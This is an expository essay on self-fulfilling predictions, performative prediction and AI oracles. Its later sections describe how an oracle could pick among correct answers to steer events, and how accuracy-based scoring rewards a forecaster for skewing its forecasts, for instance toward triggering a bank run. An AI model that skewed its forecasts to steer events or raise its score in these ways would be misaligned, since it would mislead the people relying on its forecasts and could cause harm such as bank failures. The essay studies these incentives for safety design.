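# Self-fulfilling predictions, and when it is safe to experiment with predictors that influence what they predict

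## Predictions that change what they predict

A self-fulfilling prediction comes true partly because people hear it and act in ways that make the event more likely. A prediction can also prevent the event it predicts, as when a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads and the jam never forms. Sociologists, economists and philosophers have written about such predictions since the middle of the twentieth century. Machine learning researchers began studying them much later, under the name "performative prediction".

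The term comes from sociology. Merton (1948) introduced it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* with the example of an invented bank. In 1932, the Last National Bank is healthy, and a large part of its resources is liquid. One Wednesday, an unusual number of depositors queue at the bank after hearing a rumour that it is insolvent. Those who believe the rumour want to withdraw their money before the others do, and the growing queue makes the rumour more believable. No bank holds enough cash to pay everybody at once, so the Last National fails, even though it was solvent when the rumour began and would have lasted for many years without it.

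Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false view of a situation that prompts new behaviour, which "makes the originally false conception come true". He contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict about its return. He also explained that such errors last, in what he called a "reign of error", because whoever spread the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof of having been right.

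Merton's main subject was race in the United States. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that Black workers broke strikes. Many of the excluded workers, unemployed after the First World War, then took jobs from employers whose workers were on strike, which seemed to confirm the unionists' claim. Merton thought the exclusion came first because Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries whose unions had begun to admit Black members.

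### The response function

To compare these cases, let p be the probability that a forecaster announces for an event, and let the response function f(p) be the event's true probability once people have heard the announcement. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) uses a similar function to study how to reward forecasters who can affect what they forecast. In that paper, f(p) is the forecaster's own belief after announcing p, which matches the true probability if the forecaster knows the situation well.

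The function f is flat for the comet, because announcements don't affect the chance that it returns. For the Last National Bank, f rises, because a more alarming forecast leads more depositors to withdraw their money.

A prediction p is self-consistent if f(p) = p, that is, if it is still correct after it is announced. Such a prediction is a fixed point of f. Self-consistency matters to anyone who uses a forecast, because if f(p) is far from p, the true chance of the event may be much higher or lower than the published number, and the reader learns little from it.

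A self-fulfilling prediction is a self-consistent prediction that is correct partly because it was announced. If the forecaster had said nothing, the event would have been less likely. Suppose the Last National Bank has a 5% chance of failing if nobody says anything, and a 90% chance of failing if a trusted newspaper puts the chance at 90%. The newspaper's forecast is then correct because the newspaper published it. The same event can have several self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of a bank-run function for which three different forecasts would each be correct if announced.

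A self-defeating prediction is one whose announcement makes it wrong. Merton mentioned this type in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy", but did not discuss it further. In *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, Harel (2026) takes the usual example from the philosopher Buck. An economist predicts a wheat glut and a sharp fall in price. The growers believe the forecast and use so much of their land for other purposes that there is no glut, and the price may even rise a little.

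In an example with invented numbers, the wheat price has a 60% chance of collapsing if the economist says nothing, and a chance of f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p if the economist announces a probability of p. Announcing 60% lowers the true chance to 30%, so the forecast defeats itself. Only an announcement of 40% will be correct, because p = 0.4 is the only solution to p = 0.6 − 0.5p.

But this forecast is not self-fulfilling in Merton's sense, because the collapse was 40% likely with the forecast and would have been 60% likely without it. The correct forecast of the comet is not self-fulfilling either, since it had no effect on the outcome. So a forecast can be a situation's only fixed point without bringing about the event it predicts. Oesterheld and colleagues use "self-fulfilling" more broadly than Merton, for every fixed point, including the wheat and comet forecasts.

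### Being right, and making oneself right

A forecast can be accurate without having caused its own success, and it can cause its own success without anyone having planned it. These three properties are easy to confuse, and each needs its own test.

| Property of the prediction | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It is accurate | It matches what happens | A forecaster seals the words "the bypass will jam" in an envelope, and the bypass jams |
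| It is self-consistent | It is correct if announced | An almanac announces the return of Halley's comet |
| It caused its own truth | Without the announcement the event would have been less likely | The rumour of insolvency closes the Last National Bank |
| Its maker intended that effect | The maker chose the prediction in order to bring the event about | A swindler promises high returns to attract the deposits that will pay them |

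The sealed traffic forecast was accurate, but it might well have been wrong if drivers had heard it on the radio. The person who started the rumour about the bank may have sincerely believed it. The swindler is a real person, Charles Ponzi. In his Boston scheme of 1920, he eventually promised 50% in 45 days and paid early investors with later investors' money, so for a time the promise held because people believed it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) counts such deliberate instigators among the reasons false beliefs take hold. Intending a prediction to fulfil itself does not guarantee that it will, and many people start rumours that come to nothing.

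Causation is the hardest of the four to establish. Biggs describes a teacher who believes that a pupil is gifted and therefore teaches the pupil better, so that the pupil does well. In the rival sequence, the pupil was gifted from the start and the teacher merely noticed. The two cases look the same to an observer in the classroom, but if the teacher had believed the pupil to be mediocre, the pupil would have done worse only in the first case. Asking what would have happened under a different belief also avoids a difficulty in Merton's definition, which requires the belief to be false at the outset. When police charge an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is hard to say whether the crowd was really violent beforehand, but one can still ask what it would have done if the police had held off.

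Biggs adds the condition that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the causation. This excludes conventions such as driving on the left in Britain, where drivers keep left because they expect others to and know that this is why. The condition is too strict for forecasts, because a prediction can be self-fulfilling even if the forecaster understands exactly how announcing it will produce the event.

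A bank run may cause a failure or result from its approach, and it is easy to confuse the two. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) show both cases with a simple model in *Bank Failures*. Take a bank that owes its depositors 90, holds 20 in cash and has lent out 80. If all the depositors wait, the loans need to bring in 70, or 87.5% of the sum lent. If the loans will bring in less than this, the bank is insolvent and a run only hastens its failure. If all the depositors withdraw at once, the cash runs out, a receiver takes over, and the loans lose, say, a quarter of their value. To cover the remaining 70, they would have had to be worth about 93 before that loss, or 117% of the sum lent. A bank between the two thresholds survives if its depositors stay calm and fails if they all run, and only in this range can a false belief bring down a sound bank. In general, the thresholds are (D − C)/L and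 (D − C)/((1 − ρ)L), where D is deposits, C is cash, L is loans and ρ is the share of the loans' value that receivership destroys.

In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) collected 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934 from old newspapers. Strong banks suffered runs too, especially after bad news about the economy or other banks, but usually only the weak ones failed. The strong ones borrowed from other banks, gave public signs of their strength or temporarily stopped paying out. In their review, the same economists report that creditors of failed banks recovered on average about 75% of what the banks owed them. Recoveries were low even where a run had come first, which suggests that most of these banks were already insolvent, unless receivership itself destroyed a great deal of value. Biggs takes the Chicago panic of 1932 to be the setting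 of Merton's parable, and the research he cites found that the banks that failed in that panic had been weaker beforehand than those that survived.

So Merton's mechanism is possible, but it probably explains few actual bank failures. It better explains temporary suspensions of payments. Biggs cites a study of the panic of 1893 that could not distinguish the banks that suspended payments and later reopened from those that came through untouched, so runs apparently forced some sound banks to close temporarily. A forecast that a bank will suspend payments may therefore fulfil itself even if a forecast that the same bank will fail would not. The response function depends on which event is forecast, so rewording the question can change it.

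### Private and public predictions

A private prediction never reaches the people who could react to it, while a public prediction does. In the wheat example, 60% was correct as a private prediction but not as a public one. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) recounts that the economists Grunberg and Modigliani investigated whether there is a public prediction that would prove correct if economic decision makers believed it. In the notation above, they were looking for a fixed point of f.

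A prediction can be sealed in an envelope, printed on a front page, or shared in many ways in between, and f depends on which. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, calls this the "mode of dissemination" and uses the phrase broadly. When a school puts a new pupil in the reading group for poor performers, it makes a prediction about that pupil to everyone who knows what the group is for, without anyone stating it.

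Kopec's main contribution is to allow for chance. He calls a prediction strongly reflexive if spreading it is enough to turn it from false to true or from true to false. Hardly any prediction in the social sciences meets this standard, and he uses an election to show what it leaves out. Smith leads Jones by nine votes among people who have made up their minds, and the ten remaining voters will each toss a coin. Jones wins only if all ten coins land his way, a chance of 1 in 1,024. An analyst then declares on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not meant to vote turn out for him. Smith now needs all ten coins. The broadcast has raised Jones's chance from about 0.1% to about 99.9%, yet the prediction is not strongly reflexive, because either candidate could have won with or without the broadcast.

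Kopec therefore calls a prediction weakly reflexive if its dissemination is enough to change the probability of the predicted event. Reflexivity then comes in degrees, from the election down to a forecast that changes the probability only slightly. He argues that this change can strengthen, weaken or even reverse what a correct prediction shows about the theory behind it. However, the definition concerns only the change in probability, not the forecast's accuracy. A 90% forecast that raises the chance of a bank failure from 5% to 20% is weakly self-fulfilling in Kopec's terms, but it is still far too high.

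Harel objects that definitions of this type are too broad. Suppose a scholar predicts how many articles certain open journals will publish, and the prediction comes true only because it is itself published as an article in one of them. Nobody needs to believe the prediction or react to it. Harel wants to count only cases in which agents respond to what the prediction claims. This restriction is reasonable if the subject is how people react to science, but the response function is the same whether or not the effect depends on people's reactions.

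His other, more troublesome complaint is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the announcement. Harel proposes instead to compare a theory's earlier predictions with its later ones, after people have begun to react. That helps if little else has changed in the meantime. Even then, each occasion gives one outcome after one announcement, and the rest of f must be inferred.

### Predictors that only answer questions

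In the literature on artificial intelligence, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. Oesterheld and colleagues describe it as one proposed design for safe AI, since a system that makes forecasts without pursuing its own goals might be useful yet less dangerous than one that acts. This restriction removes less influence than it seems to, because others can still act on the answers. In the bank example, the newspaper only printed a number, but its readers reacted to it. On Harel's account, advanced AI systems could also be among the agents who react.

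On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, the researchers Rubi and Johannes give the example of a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices go up, and if it predicts a fall, people sell and prices go down. Either prediction would be correct, so something in the system other than accuracy has to decide between them, and the choice makes some people richer and others poorer.

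Rubi and Johannes distinguish two ways an oracle might choose its answer. An influence-aware predictor considers the effects of each possible answer, while an influence-blind predictor ignores them and treats the rest of the world as fixed. They point out that training data may not show which kind of predictor a training process produces. If an oracle is trained on historical records in which its own forecasts never affected anything, both kinds would fit the records equally well. Their answers would differ only once people read and acted on them, and the training data contain no examples of that.

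If theory does not settle what such a predictor will do, may its makers find out by trying it? Unlike a trial of most instruments, this trial can itself cause the harm, because the only way to learn how readers respond to a forecast is to let them read it. Suppose an experimenter wants to know what depositors would do on hearing that their bank has a 90% chance of failing, and publishes that figure to find out. If the forecast turns out to be self-fulfilling, the experiment will probably have caused the bank to fail.

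## When a consistent prediction exists, and how bad it can be

A forecast is self-consistent if it would still be correct after people heard it, and some events may have no such forecast. The economist Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that correct public predictions of social events were impossible. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that they are possible in a large class of cases, and Herbert Simon did the same that year in a paper on how opinion polls affect elections.

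Under their theorem, at least one public prediction will be correct if two conditions hold. The predicted quantity must lie between fixed limits, as a probability does. The response function must also be continuous, so that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome.

For a single probability, the proof needs only the intermediate value theorem, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out. Let g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which a forecast of p turns out too low. The true probability f(p) always lies between 0 and 1, so g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0. Since f is continuous, g is too, so g(p) must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and there f(p) = p. For forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem instead.

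The theorem is about continuous quantities, whereas votes are whole numbers. But if raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than one vote, the same argument shows that some forecast will be within one vote of the result.

A more practical difficulty is that the forecaster can't work out the correct prediction from the theorem alone. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation of the market, including how much suppliers will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief gives a different correct prediction. In the wheat example of the previous section, f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p and the correct forecast was 40%. If the growers trust the forecast less and react only half as strongly, f(p) = 0.6 − 0.25p and the correct forecast is 48%. If an economist overestimates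 their trust and announces 40%, the true chance will be 50%.

Grunberg later stated the result cautiously in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), writing that in most cases of self-defeating public predictions, at least one correct prediction "conceptually" exists.

### When the response jumps

If f is not continuous, there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If a forecaster puts the chance of many cases above 50%, the authorities impose social distancing and few cases follow. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the authorities do nothing and many cases follow. So f(p) is 1 for forecasts up to 50% and 0 for forecasts above 50%, and no p satisfies f(p) = p. Every forecast is badly wrong, even though the forecaster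 understands the situation perfectly. Boeken and colleagues avoid this problem by forecasting cases separately for each policy.

One could restore continuity by making the authorities less predictable. Suppose their chance of imposing distancing rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 45% to 1 at a forecast of 55%. In this range f(p) = 5.5 − 10p, so a forecast of 50% is now correct. But at a forecast of 52% the true chance is 30%, and at 48% it is 70%. Although the theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, a forecaster with slightly imperfect knowledge could miss it by 2 percentage points and end up 22 points away from the true chance.

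How often real responses jump is disputed. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics, including Henshel in 1995, thought the 1954 theorem rarely applies because real social behaviour is so unlike the continuous responses it assumes. This objection is reasonable when one official or one rule decides. When thousands of depositors decide separately, the total response can be close to smooth even if each depositor has a sharp threshold, because the thresholds differ. Uncertainty about a single official's threshold also smooths f if f represents the forecaster's own belief.

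Having many separate decisions does not guarantee that a consistent prediction exists. Jordan studied an exchange economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Those economies must violate some condition of the theorem.

### One fixed point or several

If f is continuous and its slope is below 1 everywhere, there is at most one correct forecast. Two correct forecasts would both be fixed points of f, so between them f would rise by exactly as much as p does, and its average slope would be 1.

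Oesterheld and colleagues use a stronger condition, taken from Banach's fixed-point theorem, that works for any number of outcomes. A change in the forecast must always change the true probabilities by at most a fixed fraction L of that change, with L below 1. For a single probability, the slope must then stay between −L and L. Under this condition, the forecaster can find the fixed point by announcing any forecast, seeing what the true probabilities become, announcing those instead, and repeating. Each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most L. In the wheat example, the slope is −0.5, so forecasts starting at 60% go to 30%, 45%, 37.5% and about 41%, approaching 40%.

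The lower limit on the slope matters only for this procedure. In the smoothed epidemic example, the slope is −10 near the fixed point, and there is still only one correct forecast. But a forecaster who starts at 49% moves to 60%, then 0%, then 100%, and after that alternates between predicting no epidemic and a certain one.

Palacio-Vera connects the direction of the slope with two types of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. In his model, people revise their expectations after each error. With enough hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people will believe the public prediction. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction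 is possible even when a correct private one is not. The outcome therefore tends to depend more on whom people believe, and less on the facts, among trackers than among hermits.

Depositors in the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues behave like trackers. A newspaper announces a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

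The last term vanishes at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the three fixed points. The slope of f is 0.4 at 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9. In each round of correction, an error in the forecast shrinks to about 40% of its size near 0.1 and to about 64% near 0.9. Near 0.6 it grows by more than a fifth, so 0.6 is a tipping point. The table shows what happens when the newspaper starts on either side of 0.6 and repeatedly replaces its forecast with the true probability that the last forecast produced.

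| Rounds of correction | Starting at 55% | Starting at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 72% |
| 10 | 22% | 83% |
| 15 | 10% | 89% |

A real bank would probably fail or recover before the newspaper published its fifteenth correction. But a newspaper that knew f could calculate all the corrections in advance and publish only the last number. An initial guess 10 points higher would then raise the chance of a run from 10% to 89%.

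Requiring accuracy barely narrows down which forecast to publish. For any announced probability between 10% and 90%, the true probability differs by at most 5.4 percentage points. The gap is largest when the forecaster announces 30%, where the true probability is 24.6%. A forecaster who allowed an error of that size could choose almost any level of danger for the bank and still count as accurate.

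Statistical tests applied to many forecasts can be just as permissive. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, a 2025 paper, drops the assumption that responses are smooth and still finds predictors that are calibrated in a demanding sense. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the event happened about 30% of the times it announced 30%. But a predictor can meet a very strict version of this standard, the paper shows, and still have the largest expected error of any predictor it could be compared with. In the extreme case f(p) = p, every forecast is perfectly calibrated because the event's probability becomes whatever is announced. Announcing 0 or 1 leaves no error, whereas announcing 50% makes the outcome a coin toss, with an expected squared error of 0.25, the highest possible in this example.

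### A single correct prediction can be extreme

When there are several fixed points, a predictor can choose among them, and a scoring rule may favour a harmful one. Having only one fixed point removes that choice. In the discussion under *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the Alignment Forum, one participant calls this case "probably also safer". Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using a predictor that reports fixed points only where the sole fixed point is also desirable. A thought experiment about a perverse donor shows why having only one fixed point is not enough.

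A donor can give a charity up to £2,000,000 and has already written a cheque for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, he asks the charity to predict the amount it will receive. He then tears up the cheque and writes one for £1 less than the prediction, with a minimum of £0. The only accurate prediction is £0, and the charity gets nothing. A more generous donor adds £1 to the prediction, up to his maximum, and then the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. Both results would be the same if the original cheque were for a different amount, or if the donor added or subtracted a penny instead of a pound.

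If the generous donor had no maximum, the theorem's requirement of fixed limits would fail, and no prediction would be correct. No prediction would be correct either if he broke the continuity condition by giving nothing to anyone who predicts more than £1,999,999.

Relaxing the standard of accuracy doesn't help either. If a prediction within £1 of the truth is good enough, every amount from £0 to £2,000,000 qualifies. The average of these amounts is £1,000,000, which matches the original cheque only by coincidence, since the average would be the same if the cheque had been for £50.

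Real donors seldom behave like this. Several people usually deliberate over a donation, and nobody can give more than they have. Predictions do sometimes fulfil themselves in politics, but often the contest is so close that it could have gone either way, and the prediction has only a small effect. So correct public predictions may usually be fairly close to what would have happened without them.

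Suppose the donor follows the prediction only partly, so that he gives B + s(P − B) − 1 pounds, where P is the prediction, B is the £1,000,000 he first intended, and s measures how closely he follows. The correct prediction is then 1/(1 − s) pounds below B, which is £10 if he follows 90% of the way and £100 if he follows 99% of the way. The one-pound reduction wipes out the whole donation only when s is almost exactly 1. The perverse donor is a borderline case, with s equal to 1 across nearly the whole range of predictions.

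However, people may react much more strongly when a prediction suggests a course of action they hadn't considered. Imagine the owner of a company worth £1,000,000 who makes £100,000 a year and asks a very capable AI system to predict next year's profit. If the answer is zero, the owner may conclude that the system has foreseen some disaster and close the company, which makes the prediction correct. If the answer is £10,000,000, the owner may look for the one project that could possibly earn that much, cancel everything else and put all the money into it, and the extra funding may make the project succeed. In a stranger case, the system predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20, whose digits, read as positions in the alphabet, spell "SUPERINT". The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then earns the predicted profit.

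The last case is far-fetched, and a system that has only made routine market forecasts would be unlikely to come up with it. But the case of the closed company is ordinary. The owner treats the forecast as evidence about the world, as people usually do with forecasts they trust, and acts on it. Since the forecast gave people the idea, what they would have done without it is a poor guide to what they will do after seeing it.

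### Taking the choice away from the oracle

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, accepts that an oracle's answers will influence events, because people consult it to act on what they learn. He worries that a capable system might come to use its choice among several correct answers to bring about outcomes it prefers. He would remove that choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities that is determined by a rule people fix in advance.

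He offers the proposal as a complement to the "Scientist AI" programme of LawZero, a research organisation. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the programme's aim as building a highly intelligent system that understands the world without preferring any particular course of events.

Let C be the reported set and f(C) the true probability once readers have seen C. The empty set stands for a refusal to answer, so f(∅) is the probability when the oracle gives no information. Heitzig calls f(∅) the baseline.

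One might simply require f(C) to lie in C, but this is too weak. In the bank-run example, the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both pass, and neither is smaller than the other, so the oracle would again have to choose. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also passes, although it is useless. Heitzig therefore adds a condition about readers who narrow the answer down. A reader who sees C might settle on some part of it, C′, and act as if the oracle had reported only C′. The report must hold for every such reader, and it must not include any value that no such reader could bring about. In symbols,

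C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Let F(C) denote the right-hand side. A larger set has more parts, so F(C) can only grow when C grows. The Knaster–Tarski theorem states that such a map always has a smallest fixed point. To prove this, call C stable if F(C) lies inside C, and let M be the intersection of all stable sets. For any stable C, M lies inside C, so F(M) lies inside F(C) and therefore inside C. This holds for every stable C, so F(M) lies inside M. Applying F again shows that F(M) is also stable, so M lies inside F(M). Therefore F(M) equals M, and M is a fixed point. It is the smallest one because every fixed point is stable and so contains M.

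This argument doesn't need continuity, so an answer exists even for the epidemic that had no correct forecast. Without a forecast, the authorities do nothing and many cases follow, so 1 belongs to the set. A forecast of 1 leads them to act, which makes the outcome 0, so 0 belongs to the set too. If they prepare for the worst on reading "0 or 1", nothing else enters the set. The answer "0 or 1" is then correct but of little use to a hospital for planning.

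For ordinary probability questions, Heitzig restricts the answer to intervals, which makes the result easy to compute. He assumes that the response to single numbers is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises. He also assumes that the response to an interval stays within the range of responses to the numbers in it. The reported interval then runs from the baseline to the fixed point you would reach by starting at the baseline and repeatedly correcting the forecast.

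In the bank-run example, corrections from a baseline of 0.3 lead down to 0.1, so the oracle reports the interval from 0.1 to 0.3. Corrections from a baseline of 0.7 lead up to 0.9, so it reports 0.7 to 0.9. (The bank-run function falls very slightly for forecasts below about 0.7%, but neither calculation comes close to forecasts that low.) The interval must follow the direction of the corrections. From a baseline of 0.55, the nearest fixed point that attracts forecasts is 0.9, but corrections lead down to 0.1. An interval from 0.55 to 0.9 would fail because a reader who settled on 0.55 would produce a probability of 0.54, which is outside the interval.

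If the assumptions fail, or if the oracle may report any set at all, the answers get messier. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. The baseline is 0.4, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct. Ambiguous answers unsettle her, which breaks the second assumption. The smallest set is then the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 plus isolated points up to 0.40, so it leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. Heitzig also defines a wider, "even-handed" answer, the smallest set that satisfies the condition and contains the baseline and every correct single number. For the startup, it runs from 0.10 to 0.90.

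Heitzig suggests building the oracle in two parts. A network would estimate f(C) for hypothetical reports and be rewarded in training only for the accuracy of these estimates. A separate fixed procedure would search for the smallest set, and the network would receive no training signal about the result. Training would then not reward the network for steering the search.

### Neutral answers that do harm

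Even if all of this works, the oracle's answer can leave people worse off than no answer would. Suppose the bank's baseline is 70% and depositors respond to an interval as they would to its midpoint. When they read "70% to 90%", they act as if the newspaper had announced 80%, and the chance of a run rises to about 82%. For the perverse donor, the oracle would report an interval from £0 to £1,000,000. If he also responds to the midpoint, he writes a cheque for £499,999, and the charity loses half its money even though the oracle had no choice about what to report.

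A better forecast for the bank was 10%, which would have been equally correct and would have made a run unlikely. Heitzig defends leaving it out because someone who starts at the baseline and corrects step by step will never reach it. But a trusted newspaper could simply publish 10%. Doing so to save the bank means preferring one outcome to another, and Heitzig wants to keep such preferences out of the machine. People could make that choice instead. Heitzig notes that the Scientist AI programme's own proposals for choosing among consistent answers include favouring the one with the lower predicted probability of harm. The proposals would require the criteria to be written in advance and open to audit. Such a rule reintroduces a value judgement, but it would save the bank if the people who write it can agree on what counts as harm.

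The smallest-set rule also shifts some of the influence to whoever estimates the baseline or chooses when to ask. With a baseline of 59%, the oracle reports 10% to 59%, and with a baseline of 61%, it reports 61% to 90%. The estimate, or the decision to ask on the day a rumour is at its height, may therefore determine which answer depositors see. A refusal to answer can itself alarm them, so the baseline is not necessarily what would have happened if nobody had consulted the oracle. The even-handed answer is 10% to 90% in both cases, so it avoids this sensitivity but tells depositors very little.

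Heitzig's condition loses precision even when there is only one correct forecast, and so no choice between forecasts to remove. In the wheat market, the only correct forecast is 40%, but every answer that meets the condition must include the baseline of 60%, which would be wrong if announced on its own. If growers respond to the midpoint of an interval, the smallest such interval is 30% to 60%. An economist who knew the response function well enough to compute this interval could have published 40% instead.

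The computation also requires a lot of knowledge about how people respond. A single forecast requires an estimate of f at one point, but Heitzig's rule requires estimates for many hypothetical reports, including reports that are sets. He lists this as an open problem, because we observe the response to only one report on each occasion.

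## What a predictor rewarded for accuracy will say

Which forecast a forecaster announces depends on the forecaster's goals, not just on which forecasts would be correct. People who employ forecasters usually try to influence that choice by paying for accuracy. If the announcement can't affect the event, the right payments make an honest forecast the most profitable one. But if it can, the same payments can make a false forecast more profitable than a true one, even when only one forecast would be correct.

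### Why honesty pays when the forecast has no effect

A scoring rule gives a forecaster points based on the forecast and what happens. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster who announces a probability p receives 1 − 2(1 − p)² points if the event happens and 1 − 2p² if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% therefore earns 0.82 points if the event happens and 0.02 if it doesn't. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster receives ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, so a forecaster who gives an event zero probability scores minus infinity if it happens. AI companies use the logarithmic score, with the sign reversed, to train large language models.

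If the event's true probability is q, the expected quadratic score is

S(p, q) = 1 − 2(p − q)² − 2q(1 − q).

The second term penalizes inaccuracy, and the third penalizes the uncertainty of the event itself. If the forecast doesn't affect q, the forecaster can't change the third term, and the best report is p = q. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. The quadratic and logarithmic scores are strictly proper.

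The statisticians Gneiting and Raftery found a general form for such rules, which Oesterheld and colleagues use throughout their paper. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast of p, and let g(p) be the slope of G. Then

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

and the rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere. The right-hand side is the height, at q, of the line that touches the graph of G at p. That line lies below the graph except where it touches, so a forecaster who announces anything other than q earns less than G(q).

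G, an honest forecaster's expected score, can't be flat if it is strictly convex. For the quadratic score, G is 1 at probabilities of 0 and 1 and 0.5 at a probability of 50%, so an honest forecaster expects a higher score on predictable events than on unpredictable ones. This does no harm with Halley's comet, because astronomers can't make its return any more or less certain. But a forecaster who can influence the event can raise the score either by being right or by making the event more predictable.

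### One case worked in full

Suppose a well-known critic announces the chance that a concert will sell out. Each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the true chance by 0.3 points, so that

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7).

The only correct forecast is 70%. The critic knows f and wants the highest possible expected quadratic score.

| Announced chance | True chance | Lost to inaccuracy | Lost to uncertainty | Expected score |
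|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.420 | 0.580 |
| 71% | 70.3% | 0.0001 | 0.418 | 0.582 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.022 | 0.380 | 0.598 |
| 100% | 79% | 0.088 | 0.332 | 0.580 |

Raising the forecast from 70% to 71% lowers the critic's expected score by about 0.0001 through lost accuracy, but raises it by about 0.0024 because the concert becomes more certain to sell out. The loss is much smaller because it grows with the square of the error, while the gain grows roughly in proportion to the error. Substituting f(p) for q gives an expected score of 0.02 + 1.36p − 0.8p², which is highest at p = 0.85. Every forecast between 70% and 100% scores higher than the accurate forecast of 70%, and a forecast of 100% scores the same as 70%.

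The score works like a bet. After announcing 70%, the critic earns 0.8 points more if the concert sells out than if it doesn't, so the critic has a stake in it selling out. Under the quadratic score, only a forecast of 50% leaves the forecaster with no stake in the outcome.

Under the logarithmic score, the critic's best report is also inaccurate, but less so. It is about 79.5%, when the true chance is about 72.8%. The error is 6.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 under the quadratic score.

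A forecaster can sometimes gain by making a forecast less extreme rather than exaggerating it. In the wheat market, the chance of a price collapse after a forecast of p was f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, and the only correct forecast was 40%. The quadratic score is highest at a forecast of 42.5%, which lowers the true chance to 38.75%. The economist moves the forecast towards 50% to push the true chance away from 50%. The economist gains only 0.0025 points, and the critic gains only 0.018. A forecaster who maximises the score only roughly might never find such small improvements.

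### Calm and panic

In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct, with expected quadratic scores of 0.82, 0.52 and 0.82. A forecaster who announces only correct forecasts and wants the highest score will avoid 60%, but has no reason to prefer 10%, which makes calm likely, to 90%, which makes a panic likely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, if one correct forecast is a weighted average of others, at least one of the others has a higher expected score. The forecaster therefore has a reason to choose a more extreme forecast over the average.

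If the forecaster may also announce incorrect forecasts, the tie disappears. The best forecast on the calm side is about 3%, which leaves an 8.2% chance of a run and scores 0.844. Announcing that a run is certain leads to a 94.6% chance of a run and scores 0.892, so the forecaster will announce that. This result depends on how depositors react in this example, where a forecast of 100% makes the outcome more certain than a forecast of 0% does. The logarithmic score also favours panic here. Neither scoring rule accounts for the harm done by a run.

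### How often, and by how much

To see how typical the critic is, we can consider response functions drawn at random from a family of smooth functions, as Oesterheld and colleagues do. They assume that the scoring rule is also smooth and that the height and slope of f at each point have a bounded joint density, so the pair doesn't bunch at particular values. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both correct and score-maximising.

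The reason is visible in the condition for a best report. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, a small change in either direction must leave the expected score unchanged to first order. Setting the derivative of S(p, f(p)) to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p)/g′(p).

The left-hand side is the error in the forecast. It is zero only if f is flat at p, so that a slightly different forecast would have no effect, or if g(p) is zero, which under the quadratic and logarithmic scores happens only at 50%. A randomly drawn f almost never has a fixed point where either condition holds.

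The theorem doesn't cover an important group of forecasts, those with a real chance of having no influence at all. For these, as with the comet, f is flat with positive probability, which the assumptions rule out. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the error, which could be only a thousandth of a percentage point.

The same equation gives the size of the error. For the quadratic score, g(p)/g′(p) equals p − 0.5, so the error is the slope of f multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. For the critic, this is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105. For the logarithmic score, the ratio is p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p)), which is at most about 0.224. If the slope of f always lies between −L and L, the error is at most L/2 under the quadratic score and about 0.224L under the logarithmic score. These limits also hold if the best report is 0 or 1.

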